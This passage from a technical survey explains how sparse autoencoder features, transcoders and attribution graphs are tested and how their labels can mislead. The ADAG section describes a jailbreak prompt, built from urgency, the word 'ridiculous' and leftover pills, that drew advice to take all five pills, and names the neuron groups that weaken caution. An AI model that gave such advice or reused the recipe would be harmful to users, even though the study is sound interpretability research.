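It is hard to judge an SAE without knowing what a good dictionary for the task would look like. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore built one from labelled prompts. They described each sentence by three attributes: the right name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then approximated an activation $a$ of any head in the circuit as

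$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{right}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over the dataset. The vector for each value of an attribute is also an average. For example, the vector for "Mary" as the right name is the mean activation over all prompts where "Mary" is the right name, minus $\bar{a}$. Computing these vectors took 20,000 prompts.

Makelov and colleagues compared this supervised dictionary with SAEs trained on the task's own prompts and on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. They first tested approximation by replacing activations with their reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task. They also removed the reconstructions and kept the error terms, to see whether these still held useful information. The supervised dictionary and the SAEs trained on the task did well, but the SAEs trained on general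 text did not. This is a problem for feature-first analysis, which relies on general dictionaries. The other SAE study had a more favourable result for layers 1 to 6.

The second comparison tested how well edits to the activation could control the model's prediction. For example, to change the correct name from "Mary" to "Mike", the researchers removed one feature from the activation and added another. They then checked whether the model predicted the same token as it did when given the activation from a prompt containing "Mike". Because replacing nearly the whole activation would pass this test trivially, they also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

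Standard SAEs were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary at this, even when trained on the task. Two newer designs came close: gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and top-k SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features. They did best when an algorithm chose the features that brought the activation nearest to its target, regardless of what those features meant. Choosing features by their interpretation was less reliable. A dictionary can therefore help researchers control a model without giving them the right labels for its features.

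For interpretability, Makelov and colleagues scored how well each feature matched a description such as "the right name is Mary". Precision is the share of the feature's active prompts that fit the description, recall is the share of fitting prompts on which the feature is active, and the score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

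Many features scored above 0.8, which requires both precision and recall to be at least 0.67. But the researchers found two ways a dictionary of interpretable features can be misleading.

In occlusion, features for a larger signal crowd out those for a smaller one. In the queries of one name mover head, removing either the right name or the repeated name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Over a wide range of SAE settings, up to 85% of the right names had a feature with a score of at least 0.5, but never more than 10% of the repeated names did. Anyone who relied on the interpretable features would therefore see only one of two comparably important signals. The vectors for the right names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. Training penalises squared error, so representing a longer vector reduces the loss more, whether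 or not that vector matters more to the answer.

The other problem is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two possible values, yet the SAEs often represented it with ten or more features. Each was active on a small group of prompts with no clear common meaning, and the groups hardly overlapped. Similar splits appeared with different random seeds and different training data more often than chance would explain. In a toy model with two clusters of points, an SAE with many features achieved a lower training loss than an ideal one with a feature for each cluster. This held even with unlimited data, so more data would not necessarily fix the problem. Makelov and colleagues add that a split isn't necessarily an error, since the order may not be part of the most compact description of the activations. Still, a researcher studying a single prompt might see one of these features without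 realising that it was part of a simple two-way distinction.

Both examples come from SAEs trained on the task's prompts, and they concern a single head. They don't show how common the problems are in general dictionaries. In layer 5, Kissane and colleagues found that three features captured most of what mattered about the same two-way distinction. (In both studies' standard sentences, coming first and coming before "and" amount to the same thing.)

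Makelov and colleagues also tried a general dictionary on a different task and model. Their prompts described a child who loved an animal and a sport, and ended "So [the child] really loved both". The small model and its SAEs were trained on the same children's stories. Changing up to eight SAE features did not match the effect of the supervised dictionary, which needs only one feature for each animal or sport.

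### Two induction heads that looked redundant

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends to "B" and raises its score as the next token. Models often have several such heads, and it was unclear why a model would need more than one. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5 alone, heads 5.1 and 5.5.

Kissane and colleagues compared the features that each head produces. Their SAEs take the outputs of a layer's heads laid end to end, so the direction $d_i$ of each feature has a separate section $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$. The share of a feature that belongs to head $k$ is

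$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If the section for head 5.1 has length 0.8 and the lengths of all the sections add up to 1.6, the head's share is 0.5. The researchers took the ten features with the highest share for each head and looked at the texts that activated them most. The features for head 5.1 tended to respond when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as in "A B C … A B". This suggested that head 5.1 specialises in long matches, while head 5.5 needs only one matching token.

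The researchers confirmed this without the SAEs. They generated random sequences that repeat, varied how many tokens matched, and measured each head's attention to the token that should come next. Head 5.1's attention to that token was less than 0.3 with one matching token and rose to more than 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5's attention was already about 0.7 with one matching token.

They also found long matches in ordinary text and replaced one token so that only a single match remained. Head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct token also rose sharply with longer matches, while head 5.5's stayed fairly constant. In a random sample of text, most of the places where head 5.1 attended strongly to a token were long matches.

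This is the best case for starting with a dictionary. The hypothesis came from the SAE's weights and stored passages, without any prompts written for the purpose, and the confirming evidence is independent of the SAE. The researchers already knew that both heads perform induction. An earlier study of a two-layer model had also described long-match induction, though it found the behaviour in both of that model's induction heads. The new finding was that the two heads in GPT-2 Small divide induction between them.

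The method is better at showing that a head has several roles than at showing that it has only one. Ten features are a small sample, and ranking them by a head's share can hide a less prominent role. Kissane and colleagues found that the top ten features were all closely related for only 14 of the model's 144 heads. So the experiments show how the two heads differ on induction, but don't fully describe either.

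### Later years in GPT-2 Small

In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien used a dataset to study how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They found that the layer 10 MLP is important to this behaviour and examined how its neurons work.

Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with transcoders. They traced the most important paths for one prompt, which led from the answer back to features in the layer 10 transcoder, and from there through an attention head in layer 9 to earlier features. This single prompt was enough to recover the outline that the earlier study had found.

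To learn what the features do, however, they used all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is a two-digit number. They selected the layer 10 features whose activations varied most over these prompts. The strongest inputs to these features through the layer 9 head came from features for two-digit numbers. The same connections were among the strongest when computed from the weights alone, without any prompt. Only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is good evidence that the connections are not just a product of the chosen prompts. The layer 10 features respond to years in certain ranges, and they raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

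Dunefsky and colleagues then compared these features with neurons. They ranked the 100 most variable of each and set all but the top few to zero. They measured performance as the probability the model gives to valid years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance.

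Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance. The feature raised the scores of all years about equally, so it didn't help distinguish later years from earlier ones. Leaving it out prevented the drop, but the remaining features still did not match the full model. Ranking features by variance has this weakness because variance measures how much a feature changes, not whether the change helps.

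A small experiment by Makelov and colleagues supports the view that a few features can control the behaviour. They trained SAEs on prompts with starting years from 1701 to 1720 and exchanged two features in the outputs of seven attention heads. In 90% of cases, the model's prediction then matched the one it made with activations from another starting year, compared with 38% without any change. But these SAEs, too, were trained on the task.

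Lindsey and colleagues report that researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, got a less tidy result from an attribution graph. The researchers used cross-layer transcoders and the single prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some of the features were narrow. One was active only if the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted numbers above 11 and suppressed those below. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, which works better than chance but is often wrong. A parity feature responded to odd starting years and promoted even final years, which has no obvious use in the task.

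This picture differs from that of the original study, mainly because some of the features respond to so few inputs. The model may combine many crude rules, or it may perform a more general comparison, which the transcoder divides into narrow pieces because its training rewards having few features active at once. The Goodfire researchers consider the second explanation likely, and suggest that graphs for many different years could reveal more of the whole mechanism.

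The results from the 100 prompts make this plausible. If different features cover different ranges of years, they could together perform a general comparison, even though any one prompt would activate only some of them. The parity feature is harder to explain this way. One could test its role by checking whether the model favours even final years after odd starting years, and whether setting the feature to zero removes this preference.

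### Addition by rotation or by lookup

The same uncertainty arises with addition, where the two accounts of the mechanism differ more. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a study by Kantamneni and colleagues presents evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix-like curve and add them with trigonometric operations. A helix is a circle stretched along a line, so numbers with the same last digit can share an angle while being at different points along its length.

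A simplified example with a single circle shows how this can work. Place each last digit $n$ at an angle of $36n$ degrees, so that ten digits fill the circle. For 57 + 39, the last digits are at 252° and 324°. These angles add up to 576°, which is the same as 216°, the angle for 6. The answer, 96, does end in 6. A network can add angles through identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

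and the same operation works for every pair of digits.

The features in attribution graphs for addition instead resemble entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs. For example, a feature might be active when one number ends in 7 and the other in 9, and promote answers that end in 6. There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so a complete table of this kind would need up to 100 entries, while the rotation needs one rule.

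Both accounts can give the right answer to every sum, so correct predictions don't help to choose between them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the transcoders, which are trained to preserve information but not geometry. Transcoders can therefore "shatter" a circle into separate points while still imitating the model's output. A graph for 57 + 39 would then show the right entry for that sum but not the circle. Results like Kantamneni and colleagues' usually come from studying many related prompts together and looking for what they share.

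### When features sharpened the picture

The studies differ in how much they relied on prompts and on earlier work:

| Feature study | Prompts used to form the hypothesis | Known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, Kissane and colleagues | 100, with both orders of the names | the circuit of heads, including the relevant layers and token |
| Induction, Kissane and colleagues | none, only stored passages | that both heads perform induction |
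| Later years, Dunefsky and colleagues | 1, then 100 | that the layer 10 MLP matters |
| Later years, Goodfire | 1 | the earlier dataset study |

The clearest gains came where the model's behaviour depends on a yes-or-no condition: whether a name came before "and", or whether more than one token matches. Sparse features suit such conditions because they are either active or inactive. Years and numbers form an ordered range, and a model may handle the whole range with one operation. A dictionary tends to split such an operation into separate features, and a single prompt activates only a few of them.

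The kind of quantity can't be the whole explanation, because Makelov and colleagues' SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values. How researchers followed up the features also mattered. For "and" and for induction, they wrote new prompts on which the competing explanations predicted different results. For addition, a comparable experiment would have to change the angle of a number's representation and check whether the answer shifts by the same amount for every number added to it, as the rotation account predicts.

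## How features come to be over-read

Researchers over-read a feature when they claim more about its meaning or function than the evidence supports. Suppose a researcher sees a basketball feature active at "Jordan" and concludes that the feature is why the model answers "basketball". That conclusion depends on three inferences, any of which can be wrong even when the other two are right: that the texts that activate the feature most strongly reveal its meaning, that a feature with this meaning helps produce the answer, and that no features beyond those displayed matter to the answer.

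### Labels written from examples

An SAE's features are identified only by number, so someone has to label them. A person usually reads the passages on which a feature is most active, looks for what they have in common, and writes a short description. Because dictionaries are so large, researchers often have a language model do this instead. In a pipeline that the research group EleutherAI released in 2024, the model receives passages with the activating tokens marked and writes the label. The group estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

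The passages that most strongly activate a unit can suggest a clear meaning that the unit doesn't have. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

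Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets came from the top of a ranking. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for neurons and in 14% of random sets. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the top sets for random directions, which have no special role in the model. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

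Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar. Another collection has different sentences at its edge, so the same direction shows a different pattern.

The usual remedy is to use a more varied collection of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relies on The Pile, which combines many kinds of text, and on neurons that predict one particular token, which probably behave more consistently. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. SAE features may be less prone to it than BERT's neurons, since training keeps most of them inactive on most text. But a label based on general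 text is least reliable for unusual prompts, where someone without a dataset may most want to use it.

A feature's label is also less reliable where the feature is only weakly active. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in their one-layer model. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The share is 98% where the activation exceeds 5, and 25% where the feature is barely active. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate, so a weak activation is still evidence of Arabic script, but most of the weakest activations are on something else. A researcher who finds a feature on a single prompt therefore needs to compare its activation there with its usual range.

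EleutherAI found that a labelling model given only a feature's top-activating examples wrote labels that were too narrow, and that its labels scored better when it was given examples from across the whole range of activations.

### Scoring a label

A label can be scored as a prediction of when the feature will be active. Detection tests whether the label fits a whole passage. A language model reads the label and some passages, then decides which passages activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 passages that activated it, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 that did not activate it. Fuzzing tests whether the label fits the particular words that activate the feature. Every passage activates the feature, but some have the wrong tokens marked, and the model has to pick out the passages that are marked correctly.

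Detection is better at catching labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad. One known feature is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose half of the 50 active passages contain "don't stop", half contain "won't stop", and none of the 20 inactive passages contains "stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" correctly classifies 25 of the active passages and all the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is 75%. The label "the word 'stop'" scores 100%, although it is wrong about every use of "stop" that doesn't follow "don't" or "won't".

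Harder inactive passages would expose an overly broad label, and EleutherAI experimented with taking them from features that point in similar directions. The group also had a model write new passages to fit each label, but for a significant fraction of labels, these passages didn't activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scoring model almost always failed to recognise wrongly marked passages.

### Interpretable features in untrained models

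An accurate label can also reveal nothing about what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. Labels for the random copies scored lower than labels for the trained models at the smallest sizes, but the scores were similar at the largest, even though a model with random weights can't do anything useful with language.

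The scores can fall when there is nothing to find. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had a consistent vector. The scores dropped almost to chance. In the random copies, each word still has a consistent effect on the activations, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "nature", and the label "the word 'nature'" is correct.

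A simple measure does separate the two kinds of model. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rises in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but stays low in the random copies. This agrees with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. They found many single-token features and could make little sense of the rest.

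Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models and more direct measures of abstractness. Entropy is only a rough proxy for abstractness, because a feature that fires on many unrelated tokens would also score high. A comparison with a random model tests the dictionary as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular feature that a researcher found on a prompt reflects anything the model learned.

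### What triggers a feature and what it promotes

Even a correct label of this kind describes only what activates a feature, and the feature may have almost no effect on the output. Its contribution to a token's logit may be too small to matter, or the feature may be active only where other parts of the model have already made that token very unlikely. In that case, raising the token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million makes no practical difference.

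A feature can also promote tokens quite different from those that activate it. EleutherAI labelled the features in the circuit that Marks and colleagues found for their classifier of professors and nurses. One late-layer feature was active on prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation, with no visible pattern, but it promoted tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". "Promotes female pronouns" is a good description of this feature, but it would fail a detection test, which checks only what activates the feature.

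In a one-layer model, the passages that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes agree fairly well. Bricken and colleagues had Claude label features and neurons from their activating passages, then use the labels to predict which tokens each one promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance. The one-layer model is probably a favourable case, because its features act directly on the output. In a deep model, a feature may affect the output only through many later features.

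Lists of promoted tokens can mislead too. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two separately trained one-layer models and found a pair of features that fire on "pone", a code for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. The features' activations had a correlation of 0.98, and both strongly promote the full stop that comes next. But their effects on the logits had a negative correlation, which wrongly suggests that they do opposite things. The effects differ on tokens that would never occur there, so the difference makes no difference to either model's predictions.

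Ablating a feature settles such questions for a particular prompt. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, which is good evidence that it uses the feature.

### Labels based on causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, build both sides into the label. Their system, ADAG, traces a circuit, groups its parts and describes each group without human help. They tested it on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but the same procedure could work with dictionary features. For a neuron with activation $a$, the system computes

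$$\text{in}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \text{out}_j = a\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial a}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$th token in the prompt and $\ell_j$ is the logit of a possible next token $j$. The first quantity estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer.

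The first quantity replaces looking at the words around the point where a neuron fires. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depend increasingly on words further back.

ADAG groups neurons that have both similar inputs and similar outputs. For each pair, it measures the cosine similarity of their inputs and of their outputs, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.8 and an output similarity of 0.2, the result is 0.32, below the ordinary average of 0.5. If two neurons push the answer in opposite directions, the result is 0. ADAG averages these values over the prompts and forms the groups. Language models then write and score separate descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs.

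The researchers first tried this on the Dallas prompt, using eight groups of neurons that people had assembled by hand. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the measured effects. On inputs, the automatic descriptions did about as well as an expert's, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. On outputs they did better, with 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison favours the system because it kept the best of 20 attempts. The scores also come from the same prompts that the descriptions were based on.

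ADAG then analysed the whole set of prompts about capitals and formed its own groups. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off the group for the first token of a capital's name made the model answer "Texas". These effects fit the labels and the earlier two-step account. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect.

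The second case had no known answer. Other researchers had found a prompt that made Llama give dangerous medical advice. In it, a user in a hurry complains of "ridiculous" advice and mentions five leftover pills, and the model recommends taking all five at once. They had written 150 variations, which drew dangerous advice between 0% and 88.5% of the time. Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for each variation, formed 20 groups, and then switched off or doubled each group on the original prompt. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful.

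| Label of the group | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |

One group of 13 neurons responds to "pills" and makes the model more cautious, while another group of 23 responds to "ridiculous" and weakens that caution. This is a plausible and useful explanation of why the prompt works, although 21% of the answers were incoherent when the "pills" group was turned off, compared with 5% normally.

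The results in the next two rows don't match the groups' labels. Switching off "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful answers more common but eliminated them, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made them rarer but doubled their frequency. Arora and colleagues suspect that this last group concerns following instructions in general, so its label is too specific. A label based on gradients describes small changes around the model's actual state, whereas switching off a whole group is a large change. The method also ignores any influence a neuron has on where attention heads attend.

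Causal labels improve on labels from top examples, but they still need testing. They also require a dataset. ADAG derives its descriptions from effects measured across many related prompts, and the 150 variations of the jailbreak are much like the contrasting prompts that feature-first analysis was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Features that fail to fire

Even if a researcher has labelled and tested every feature on display, something important may still be missing, because a feature can be inactive on exactly the prompts where its label implies it should be active.

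Features are sometimes over-read for a harmless reason. As Bricken and colleagues made their dictionaries larger, single features tended to split into several narrower ones. With 512 features, one covered base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three features covered it, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Nobody had expected the model to distinguish that last kind.

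In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a worse kind of splitting. They studied prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is always known. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an $F_1$ score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", which the model can spell. A feature for the word "short" activated instead.

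Ablating the "short" feature on this word affected the answer far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", as measured by a linear probe, the effect disappeared. The "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter. It contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main feature, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

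The training objective can favor a dictionary whose "starts with S" feature stays off for the word "short". Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions $s$ and $t$ of length one, and that the model represents the word "short" as $s + t$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction has to activate both at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. A dictionary with a feature for $s$ and another for $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ can activate only the second, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the second dictionary has the lower loss. The same reduction in loss is possible whenever one property always implies another.

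Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, but no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature activates in its place.

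Someone who analysed only the word "short" would see a feature for that word and might conclude that the model has memorised its spelling. The general signal for S would be present, but inside a feature with a different name.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. In a follow-up experiment on the same model, researchers scored the features in layer 5 on 5,000 prompts about words that start with E. On average, two features scored about ten times higher than any other, so a sparse circuit would probably keep only those two. Yet on about 20% of the prompts, including one about the token "Env", another feature scored highest.

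Absorption doesn't explain the unexpected top features well. A feature that had absorbed "starts with E" should point at least slightly in the same direction as the two main features. Only 6% of the unexpected top features had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. The unexpected features may be backups that activate when the main ones don't. The researchers report no ablations, so it isn't known whether the two-feature circuit would give wrong answers on these prompts.

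The natural response to absorption is to train dictionaries better. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, proposes a dictionary that learns hierarchies of features, and uses the first-letter tests to measure absorption and splitting. Such tests need a property that researchers can define in advance and check on every word, so a dictionary that passes them could still absorb properties for which no test exists. A dictionary can also lose a signal without absorption if it captures a stronger signal at the expense of a weaker one, as Makelov and colleagues found with repeated names.

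### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its initial weights, which suggests that a dictionary is not simply a list of what is in the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other, and counted it as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 30% of features were shared in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M.

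A feature can have a good label without being shared by both dictionaries. Shared features scored better on average, but some features with no close match in the other dictionary also scored very well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries than in larger ones, and more in SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than in top-k SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to a change of seed, based on two seeds. The 30% figure therefore applies to one kind of large dictionary, not to SAEs in general.

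The features that change between runs may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable features mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, against 11.3% for stable ones, so many of the unstable features respond to fragments of words.

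Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features occupy much the same subspace in every run, so they are not just noise, but each SAE divides that subspace differently. Suppose one dictionary contains three perpendicular directions, and another contains a direction midway between them. Its cosine similarity with each of the three is only 0.58, so it counts as unmatched, although it lies within the space they span. The region as a whole is therefore a property of the model, but how it is split into individually labelled features depends partly on accidents of training.

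Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several training runs and kept the ones that recurred. This gave a more stable dictionary with no apparent loss of accuracy, so a hypothesis is less likely to depend on one run. However, their ablations removed random sets of features and measured the average effect on general text, so an unstable feature could still be decisive on a particular prompt. Stability also doesn't guarantee a correct label, because absorption follows from the training objective and could recur with every seed.

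### No correct size

The features in a dictionary also depend on its size, and a larger dictionary does more than add what a smaller one lacks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) transferred features from large SAEs to small ones. Some improved the small SAE by adding information it had missed, while others could replace features it already had. Training another SAE on a large dictionary's own directions showed that many of these were combinations of simpler ones. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, a feature for Einstein breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

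A small dictionary is incomplete, and a large one contains features that aren't basic units. Leask suggests choosing the size to suit the task. This is sensible when the task is known, but a researcher who starts with a puzzling prompt may not know whether the right level of detail is a single "Einstein" feature or separate features for "German" and "physicist". Adding features makes a dictionary more complete, but it also increases absorption and reduces the overlap between seeds.

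A dictionary of any size leaves some of the activation in the error term. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's MLP activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 features, they kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. A dictionary 32 times as large kept 94.5%. They warn against relying too much on such percentages, because each further gain is likely to need more features than the last.

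According to Chanin and colleagues, work by Engels and colleagues shows that not all of the sparse autoencoder's error breaks down into linear directions. If so, part of what the model represents may be out of reach for any dictionary of this type, however large. A ranked list of features doesn't show where information is missing, as the error nodes in an attribution graph do.

### Using features only as leads

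Many researchers accept these problems and make a more modest claim. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model uses. On this view, a wrong label does little harm, because researchers use a feature only to choose an experiment and draw their conclusions from the result. The surname test that Batson and colleagues ran would have been just as informative if their "Judas Priest" feature had arisen by chance in one training run.

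This answers the objections about misleading labels and unstable features fairly well, provided someone does the experiment. It doesn't help with what the dictionary leaves out, because researchers have no lead to test when a feature is missing, absorbed into another or part of the error. A successful experiment doesn't reveal the omission either, because it can confirm that one mechanism contributes while a second goes unnoticed.

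The risk is greatest when researchers treat a feature's failure to activate as evidence that the concept is absent. Chanin and colleagues give the example of monitoring a model for bias or deception, where a feature that misses some cases would be falsely reassuring. In their first-letter experiments, linear probes trained on labelled words identified the first letters better than the features of any SAE they compared. To find out what a feature misses, researchers need examples labelled independently of the SAE.

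## From one prompt to a general mechanism

Even a complete graph with correct labels is only a trace of what influenced what on one input, whereas an algorithm gives the steps for every input of some class. For example, a program that returns the larger of two numbers copies the first number to the output when given 7 and 3, and the second when given 3 and 7. A trace that lists only where the output came from is correct in both cases, but it omits the comparison that decides which number to copy. An attribution graph can have the same gap because it takes the attention patterns as fixed.

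A graph also mixes parts that the model uses for the whole task with parts specific to one prompt. The graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has Texas features in the middle, and a graph for Oakland would have California features there. Both graphs could still come from one algorithm (find the state, then its capital), but one prompt isn't enough to tell whether the model uses it for every city. If the model uses it only for famous cities and handles obscure ones differently, a correct graph for Dallas would describe only part of the task.

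### How often the same parts recur

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much circuits vary within a task and between tasks. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

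For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit of the model and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The units were either components (attention heads and whole MLPs) or single MLP neurons. The scores came from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and, separately, from RelP. A unit belongs to the task circuit $S$ if it appears in at least half of the examples' circuits $C_i$. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

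$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example's circuit has 200 units and 40 of them are in $S$, its reuse is 20%.

To measure specificity, they set a task circuit's activations to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples. If $\Delta_{A,B}$ is the accuracy that the model loses on task $A$ without the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

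$$\Delta_{A,A} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_{A,B}$$

A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit does no more harm than removing another task's.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

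Component circuits are consistent but not specific, and the reverse is true of neuron circuits. In the Gemma models, the result for components is nearly inevitable. An example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24 of the model's 234 components, and under EAP-IG almost all of these were MLPs. The model has only 26 MLPs, so any two sets of 24 share at least 22. Removing nearly every MLP would also ruin performance on any task. The larger Llama and Qwen models leave more room for circuits to differ, but their gaps under EAP-IG were still small.

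The figure for neurons is low, but it is still more overlap than chance would produce. If each circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. Removing the few neurons that do recur also reduced accuracy more than removing an equal number of random neurons did. The difference was about half of the models' normal accuracy. These neurons matter to the task, but they are a small part of what the model uses on any one example.

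Li and Subramani tested whether SAE features are consistent and specific, but only on Gemma 2 2B, with published SAEs for the residual stream. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. On the three tasks with the highest reuse, SAEs four times as large didn't increase it. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 units against 2,242 for neuron circuits.

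On the prompts about indirect objects, ablating the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the circuits left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by at least 12, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a prompt's own top 10% contains at least four times as many features as the shared set, but the conclusion is plausible because the names differ too.

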